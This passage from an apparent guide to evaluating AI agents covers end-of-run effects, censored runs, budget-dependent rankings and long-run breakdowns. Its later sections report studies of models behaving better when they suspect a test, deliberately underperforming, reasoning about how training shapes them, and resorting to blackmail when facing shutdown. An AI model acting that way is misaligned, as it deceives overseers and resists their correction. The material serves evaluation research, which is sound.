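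An evaluator who looks at the plot before deciding where the end effect begins will tend to find one even if none exists. With ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one crosses the 5% threshold by luck is 40%. The chance is lower for overlapping windows, such as the last five steps and the last ten, but still well above 5%.

The bias also affects the corrected rate. If the evaluator tries several cuts and keeps the one that gives the cleanest middle section, that cut will often remove bad outcomes that happened by chance along with the end effect, making the agent look safer than it is.

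The safest method is to write down the cut before the test, based on the longest payback time among the agent's investments. If nobody can estimate that time, the evaluator can use half the runs to choose the cut and the other half to calculate the result. Showing the result for several cuts, such as 10, 20 and 40 steps, also lets readers see how much it depends on the cut.

### Dropping final steps or adding a terminal value

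Dropping the final steps is the right correction when behaviour changes only near the end and the evaluator wants the rate in the middle. In the invented example, removing the last ten steps of a 100-step run gives exactly 2%. Removing only five gives 2.4%, while removing 50 also gives 2% but discards nearly half of the useful data.

Trimming the final steps does not help if the end changes the agent's behaviour from the start. If an agent never explores because the test is too short, or never cooperates because it has reasoned backward from the last round, the episode has no normal middle section to keep. The evaluator also should not trim if users will give the agent real deadlines, because the test should then measure the final steps too.

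If the agent behaved normally but the record stopped before the results arrived, the evaluator should add an estimated terminal value to the score, such as the money that customers still owe a simulated business. Like any rescoring, this corrects the score but not the agent's decisions.

For tasks that either succeed or fail, the missing value is the probability that the interrupted run would have succeeded. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) need this probability to judge whether agents accurately forecast their own success. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, they define it as the share of continuations that would succeed if the evaluator resumed the run many times from the same point.

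Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 succeed, 20 fail and 20 hit the cap. Leaving out the capped runs gives a success rate of 75%. Counting them as failures gives 60%, but this assumes that none would have succeeded if continued. If a quarter of the continuations from the saved runs succeed, each capped run counts as 0.25 of a success and the estimate becomes 65%.

### Treating capped runs as censored

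Continuing every capped run can take a lot of compute. The evaluator can instead treat these runs as censored, a term from medical statistics for cases where observation stopped before the event occurred. A run capped at step 50 shows that the agent needed more than 50 steps. Leaving the run out discards that information, and counting it as failed assumes without evidence that the agent would not have succeeded with more steps.

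The Kaplan–Meier method works through the steps at which runs finished. At each one, it divides the number that finished by the number still going, which gives the chance of finishing at that point. Multiplying the chances of not finishing gives the share still unfinished:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of runs that finished at step $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still going just before it. Capped runs count toward $n_i$ until they reach their cap.

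In another invented example, ten runs attempt the same kind of task, five with a cap of 50 steps and five with a cap of 100. Three runs hit the lower cap and one hits the higher cap.

| Step | Runs still going | Finish with right answer | Finish with wrong answer | Estimated share unfinished | Estimated share right so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 30 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
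| 40 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 90 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 50% |

At step 70, only three runs are still going, because the lower cap has stopped three others. One of the remaining three finishes, so the estimated unfinished share falls by a third, from 60% to 40%. By step 100, an estimated 80% of runs would have finished, although only six of the ten did.

The last column is a running total of only the right answers. Each step adds the share unfinished just before it, multiplied by the fraction that then finish correctly. Step 70 adds 60% × 1/3 = 20%. The final estimate is 50% right, 30% wrong and 20% unfinished. Counting capped runs as failures would give 40% right, and leaving them out would give 67%.

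Ten runs are far too few for a firm conclusion. Greenwood's standard formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies to language-model agents, gives a 95% margin of about 34 percentage points on the 80% that finish. If all runs have the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier estimate up to that cap equals the fraction of runs that finished, so the method helps only when the caps differ.

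With language models, the cap often differs from one reply to the next, because a long prompt leaves less of the context window for the answer. *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length* (Nagpal, 2025) simulated this with real conversations and a window of 512 tokens. In the full data, 49.1% of replies had 256 tokens or fewer. On one part of the data, leaving out the cut-off replies gave an estimate of 65.3% for this share, and treating them as complete gave 59.8%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was much closer, at 46.6%.

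Separating right answers from wrong ones matters as much as handling the cap. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) collected 278,700 answers to mathematics questions from ten models, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma4 31B were almost equally accurate on the answers they finished, at 97.7% and 97.6%, but Qwen hit the cap in 1,350 of 13,870 attempts and Gemma in only 44. Counting all attempts, Qwen produced a right answer within the cap 88.2% of the time and Gemma 97.3%.

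Jiang and colleagues fit a model that predicts the chance of a right, wrong or unfinished answer at any budget up to the cap. Any prediction beyond the cap requires an assumption about how the chance of finishing or failing changes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failure throughout a task. Under that assumption, an agent that gets through 100 steps 80% of the time would get through 1,000 steps 11% of the time. Ord has since concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure probably falls as the task continues, which would make the 11% too low.

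In some tests, the task itself ends at the cap, so there is no later behaviour to estimate. In the waiting experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, the larger reward arrives after step 20, so no agent could have given up at step 25. The end is therefore a termination, and the survival curve describes only the 20-step task. More than 80% of agents never gave up, so the median time to giving up is unknown. The average number of steps waited within the limit, 16.5, is a safer summary.

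*SODE* (2026) records an agent that never defects as defecting in the round after the last one, as Selten and Stoecker did with their students. An agent that always cooperates is therefore recorded as 11 in a 10-round game and 21 in a 20-round game, although it behaves the same way in both. Separately reporting the share of agents that never defect would avoid this.

### When the agent decides when to stop

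The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored runs had the same prospects as those that continued. According to Raghu and colleagues, this is reasonable when a fixed budget ends the runs, but not when a monitor stops runs that seem likely to fail. The same problem arises when people stop the runs. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) considers employees who stop an agent before it finishes, so the time it needed is unknown. If they tend to stop agents that are doing badly, treating those runs as censored will make the agent look faster than it is.

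Runs in which the agent gives up can cause a similar error. Suppose, in another invented example, that 50 of 100 runs finish by step 50. Another 25 then quit because they are stuck, and 20 of the remaining 25 finish by step 100. Treating the quitters as censored assumes that 80% of them would have finished too, which gives a completion rate of 90%, but the agent finished only 70% of its runs. Quitting should be a separate outcome, like a wrong answer, so the evaluator would report 70% finished, 25% abandoned and 5% cut off.

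No statistical correction should hide a voluntary stop like the one Sonthalia and colleagues describe. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of a file with millions of items, concluded that there were only 49 items, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

Even with a fixed cap, the point at which a run is cut off can depend on how the run is going. If the software limits tokens but the evaluator counts steps, an agent that writes longer reasoning when stuck will reach the cap after fewer steps, so the censored runs will be the difficult ones. Measuring progress in tokens, the same unit as the cap, removes this problem.

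An agent that knows about the cap may hurry to submit just before reaching it, and so finish more runs at that point than it would without a cap. The Kaplan–Meier curve includes those hurried submissions, so the evaluator still needs runs with a different stated cap to measure the end effect.

### Start-up removal and batch means

For continuing tasks, the evaluator can also borrow methods from researchers who simulate queues and factories. They usually trim data from the start of a run, because a simulated factory that starts with no stock is untypical at first. They have less reason to trim the end, because a simulated queue does not behave differently as the end approaches. An agent's behaviour can be untypical at both the start and the end, so the evaluator may need to trim both.

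No automatic rule reliably determines how much of the start to remove. Awad and Glynn (2006) note in *On an Initial Transient Deletion Rule with Rigorous Theoretical Support* that most existing rules perform unevenly. Kahalé (2022) mentions in *Unbiased time-average estimators for Markov chains* the simple fallback of dropping the first tenth. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) recommends choosing a round-number cutoff safely after the start-up period and using it for all runs with the same starting conditions.

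Awad and Glynn study a rule that picks a random moment in the run, notes the state at that moment, and removes everything before the run first reached that state. If the rule removes most of the record, the run was probably too short. A language-model agent never returns to exactly the same state, because its record keeps growing. The evaluator would have to define the state by something simpler, such as the stock level in a shop, and the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

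After trimming, the evaluator has to estimate how uncertain the average is. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so treating each as an independent observation would make the result look too precise. The method of batch means divides a long run into equal blocks and treats each block's average as one observation. *A Concise History of Simulation Output Analysis* (Alexopoulos and Kelton, 2017) cites a finding that 20 to 30 blocks are enough in most cases.

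For example, an evaluator could take a 5,000-step run, remove the first and last 500 steps, and divide the rest into 20 blocks of 200. If the violation rates of the blocks have a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, the standard error is 1.2/√20 = 0.27, and the 95% margin is about 0.56. The evaluator should also check whether blocks with high violation rates tend to follow one another, which would mean the blocks are too short.

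Relying on one long run is risky when evaluating language-model agents, although simulation researchers often prefer it to many short runs because it has only one start-up period. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that every model in Vending-Bench had some runs that broke down. A single long run may contain no breakdown, or may consist mostly of the aftermath of one, and in either case its blocks would not show how much one run differs from another. Ten runs of 5,000 steps would show this, and the evaluator could use the ten run averages as the observations.

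## Judging what a bounded test says about open-ended deployment

Evaluators can estimate how an agent behaves away from the end of a run by trimming the final steps or by treating capped runs as censored. The estimate covers only the run lengths and budgets they tested. A deployment with no end date will usually exceed all of these, so evaluators still have to judge how far beyond them the estimate holds.

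### Rankings that change with the budget

In 2024, the evaluation organisation METR released RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, and gave them to both human experts and AI agents. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but half as high with 32 hours. In METR's paper, the experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours.

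An evaluator who set a two-hour limit would have concluded that agents were far better than experts at this work, but a 32-hour limit would have led to the opposite conclusion. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so the comparison reflects the value of more attempts as well as longer ones. The agents are now two years old and their scores are outdated, but more recent tests show the same dependence on the budget.

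In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems and recorded the score of every solution along the way. They converted the scores to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

The baseline for each agent's progress was simply starting again. If one agent makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m*, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are *n* to *m* that the first agent wins. Ten times as many attempts add exactly 400 Elo points, even if the agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Several agents gained faster than this at small budgets. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining more slowly, so they would have done better to spend the extra tokens on a fresh start.

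On one packing puzzle, the agent Kimi Code reached that point after 38 million tokens. Three separate sessions that split 100 million tokens were then rated 264 points higher than one long session, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points. At small budgets a single session was best, so someone who tested only at a small budget would have chosen the wrong way to use a large one.

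Liu and colleagues recreated a programming contest that had lasted about two weeks and ran two agents on it, rating them for up to 72 hours. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both. This comparison somewhat favours people, because contestants who ran out of ideas early were unlikely to finish in the top ten.

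Rankings among models can also reverse when the token limit changes. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with a cap of 256 tokens. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored 92.3% and no other model exceeded 80.2%.

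Part of the difference between models' scores on a capped test can come from answers being cut off. On competition mathematics with the highest cap, GPT-OSS 20B had the best overall score, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems where all four models finished their answers. Which model is better depends on whether users will impose a similar cap. These models and caps are small by current standards, so the study is more useful for showing how reversals happen than for choosing a model.

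*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stronger models gain from a larger budget than published tests typically use. The gains were averaged over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
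| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old budget limit may understate progress more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score as a function of the budget instead of a single number.

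The scoring is also more generous than in most deployments. A model could submit up to 999 answers and get credit if any of them was right, even without being told which one. In a secondary analysis without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who takes the final answer would get the worse one.

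### Failures that take time to appear

More time also gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran each of nine models five times as the manager of a simulated vending machine, and every model had runs that broke down. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sold goods for an average of 102 days before sales stopped, and o3-mini for 86. A 30-day test would have ended long before sales stopped in an average run of either model.

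Most breakdowns began when the agent read that a delivery would arrive on a certain date, tried to stock the machine that morning, and got an error because the goods came later in the day. A person could have recovered by checking the stock again later, but the agent pursued a problem that didn't exist. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the model declared the business closed and reported to the FBI that the continuing $2 daily fee was theft. In o3-mini's worst run, the model spent about 1,300 messages describing the commands it meant to use instead of issuing them.

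Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context cannot fully explain why the agents' sales stopped. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that limit on day 51 on average, seven weeks before its sales stopped. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, although its memory did not fill until day 111. Without that model, the correlation would be 0.81. The seven-week gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better evidence because its context had stopped growing by then. The agent was still losing its oldest messages, so forgetting could have contributed. But when Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with more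 memory did worse.

If a breakdown starts with an unlucky event that the agent cannot recover from, every extra day adds some risk, whatever the state of the agent's memory. A short test with no breakdowns may then be only weak evidence that a long deployment will avoid them.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as managers of a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full period, Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four models lasted between 58 and 73. The store began with 30,000 in cash and paid 600 a day in rent, so a manager who sold nothing could have paid the rent for 50 days, only 8 to 23 days less than those four models lasted.

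GPT-5.5 lasted 180 days but finished with a net worth of about 24,400, less than it started with. A program with access to hidden information finished with about 131,500. These figures come from each model's best run, so a typical run would be no better and might be much worse.

Strong 2026 models sometimes complete very long runs, but they can still break down. GPT-5.6 Sol did both in CEO-Bench, so its best run alone doesn't show whether it usually finishes.

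An agent can also keep working while gradually abandoning its instructions, a failure researchers call goal drift. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) distinguishes drift through action from drift through inaction. An investment agent told to buy only green companies drifts through action if it buys a polluting one for profit, and through inaction if it never sells the polluting shares it already holds. Drift through inaction is more common, and an evaluator who counts only forbidden purchases will miss it.

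*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides goal drift by cause. In commitment drift, the goal is no longer in the agent's context, for example because a summary left it out. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model loses the connection between the goal and the thing it refers to. Commitment drift can occur even if every context is short, so testing a model on long documents will not reveal it. When an agent drifts, the evaluator should check whether the agent's context still contained its instructions.

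Real deployments also differ from simulations in who is present. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's offices that Claude models ran for several months. In the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the shopkeeping agent and the AI agent that managed it sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night, until firmer instructions stopped them. They were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

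Staff stocked the shop's shelves and rescued the agents from their mistakes, so the shop's results partly reflect their work. In Vending-Bench, nobody could step in, so agents had a harder time recovering from breakdowns. But no employees tried to talk the agent into giving them discounts, either. An evaluator should not assume that one kind of test is harder in every way than the other.

### Goals that reach past the episode

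An agent could behave well up to the last step of every test and still behave differently in deployment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained how in a 2023 report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, where he distinguished two kinds of goal. Within-episode goals concern only what happens before the episode ends, such as the reward for the current task, while beyond-episode goals concern later events, such as what the model can do after its release. Carlsmith defines the episode as the period whose outcomes training rewards or punishes, which may not match one run of a test.

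Suppose an agent can gain 5 points by breaking a rule in the last step. If its goal covers only the current episode, it faces no later penalty, so it breaks the rule and the evaluator sees an end effect.

An agent with a beyond-episode goal may obey a rule during a test because its developers could notice a violation and retrain it. If it puts the chance of this at 10% and the loss at 1,000 points, breaking the rule has an expected loss of 100 points, so it obeys unless it would gain more than that. In deployment, it might put the chance at 0.1%. The expected loss is then 1 point, and it breaks the rule for any larger gain.

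The test shows no end effect because the agent values what happens after the episode, which the evaluator's score leaves out. An honest agent would produce the same record, and so would an agent with a harmless goal that extends beyond the episode, such as leaving the user's files in good order for whoever needs them next. Evaluators therefore cannot distinguish these agents by the absence of an end effect.

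A strategic agent of this kind should respond to changes in oversight rather than to the number of steps left, so the evaluator has to vary what the agent believes about who is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this by adding one line to a task built to tempt models into cheating. The line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

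The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also doesn't show why Fable 5.2 changed its behaviour. The change may have been an attempt to look good, or the model may have treated the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

Højmark and Newman (2026), of Apollo Research, give more direct evidence that models think past the episode in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models through training, although the tasks did not mention training. In some examples, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later.

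Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It matters because a model trying to keep a bad goal would need it in order to behave well during training and pursue the goal afterwards. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve goals the developers did not want.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect it to make little difference. The reasoning appeared only occasionally, and Højmark and Newman suspect that it grew out of a habit of working out what earns reward, which the model learned in reinforcement learning. A model can also mention a consequence without acting on it. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from being restrained by that knowledge, and suggests that in recent incidents the agents had the knowledge but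 were not restrained by it.

Written reasoning can be hard to interpret even when there is plenty of it. OpenAI describes models whose reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. Counting remarks about future training would therefore be a poor measure of how often a model plans around that training.

But models have sometimes acted differently because they expected a later consequence. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in a test to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Goals in the instructions strongly influenced its deception. This suggests that a model may pursue a long-term goal that someone gives it, but it is weaker evidence that the model has one of its own.

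The sceptical reading is reasonable for predicting what an agent will usually do, but it is less reassuring where a single bad action could cause serious harm. If an agent acts on such reasoning once in 10,000 runs, a test of 200 runs has a 98% chance of missing it, while a million runs in deployment would include about 100 cases.

An evaluator can test whether being told about training affects an agent's actions by giving it identical tasks, truthfully saying in some that the developer will train on the transcripts and in others that it won't. If only the agent's written reasoning changes, the sceptic has a stronger case.

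### Deployments that end

Many deployments are open-ended only from the developer's point of view. For the agent, they end when a user closes a session, a contract finishes, or the developer replaces the model. If the agent knows that such an end is coming, a test with the same kind of end matches the deployment more closely than a test without one.

The hypothetical agent breaks a rule in 2% of steps, except in the last ten, where it does so in 10%. If its users work in 50-step sessions and it can tell when a session is about to close, it breaks the rule in (40 × 2% + 10 × 10%)/50 = 3.6% of steps. An evaluator who excluded the last ten steps would report 2% and underestimate the problem by almost half. Thousands of short sessions would also produce more violations than one long run with the same total number of steps, because every session has its own last ten steps.

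Replacing a model is a more unusual ending. In experiments published in June 2025, Anthropic had models manage email at a fictional company, including emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

The scenario was highly artificial. The emails contained a threat and a convenient way to stop it, and left the model few other options. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test. Because the model formed this belief itself, the comparison was not controlled, and whatever led it to one belief may also have affected its behaviour.

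Such scenarios have become harder to use as models have got better at recognising them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Chow also reports that, in a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. Old blackmail rates therefore poorly predict how current models would react to actually being replaced.

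The experiments also combine the end of the model's work with a threat to its goal. An evaluator could separate these by running three versions of the test with the same emails. In one, the model's assignment finishes and a colleague takes over. In another, a new model with the same goal replaces it. In the third, the new model has an opposing goal. If the original model misbehaves only in the third version, the conflict over goals is the likely cause, and an ordinary end of service should not produce the same behaviour.

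### What to state about the horizon

A published result should let readers compare the test with their own deployment. These details take up less than a page:

1. The length of the runs in every unit that had a limit, and how many runs ended for each reason.
2. What the agent heard about the end, what it could have worked out, and whether it knew that it was in a test.
3. The score at several budgets, with rival agents compared at the same budget, and whether the curve was still rising at the cap.
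4. What counted at the end, including the value of anything left over.
5. The results with and without the final steps, and how the evaluator chose where to cut.
6. The number of runs, the longest run, and every breakdown with the day on which it began.
7. The kind of deployment that the test is meant to represent: how long it lasts, how it ends, and who can step in.

### A judgement on one test

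Suppose a bus company wants an agent to order spare parts for its depot indefinitely. The agent must check the supplier's safety certificate before each order. An evaluator tests the agent in a simulated depot, with 20 runs of 60 days and 10 runs of 120 days, and tells the agent the length of each run. Orders are spread evenly over the days, and no run crashes.

In the 60-day runs, the agent skips 2% of the checks in the first 39 days and 8% in the last 21. In the 120-day runs, it skips 2% through day 99 and 8% after that. The increase covers the last 21 days before the deadline in both cases, so it is an end effect. For a depot that sets no deadline, 2% is the better estimate for at least the first 99 days. If the company planned to start a fresh agent every 60 days and tell each agent about the limit, the right figure would be the average over the whole 60-day run, 4.1%.

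The runs add up to 2,400 days without a breakdown. If the risk is the same every day, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it is below about 0.125% a day, which would still allow up to a 37% chance of a breakdown over a year. The risk might also fall as the agent settles in or rise as its record grows, and the evaluator cannot tell which from 120-day runs.

The agent also knew that the depot was simulated. Before letting it place real orders, the company could have it propose orders for a month while staff make the decisions. If the agent skips more checks during that month than it did in the simulation, its good record may have depended on knowing that it was in a test.

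These results would justify a trial in which somebody reviews the orders every week, because that would catch most skipped checks and keep a breakdown from lasting for months. They would not justify running the agent without review for a year. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 year-long deployments would break down, the evaluator would need 59 year-long runs without a breakdown.
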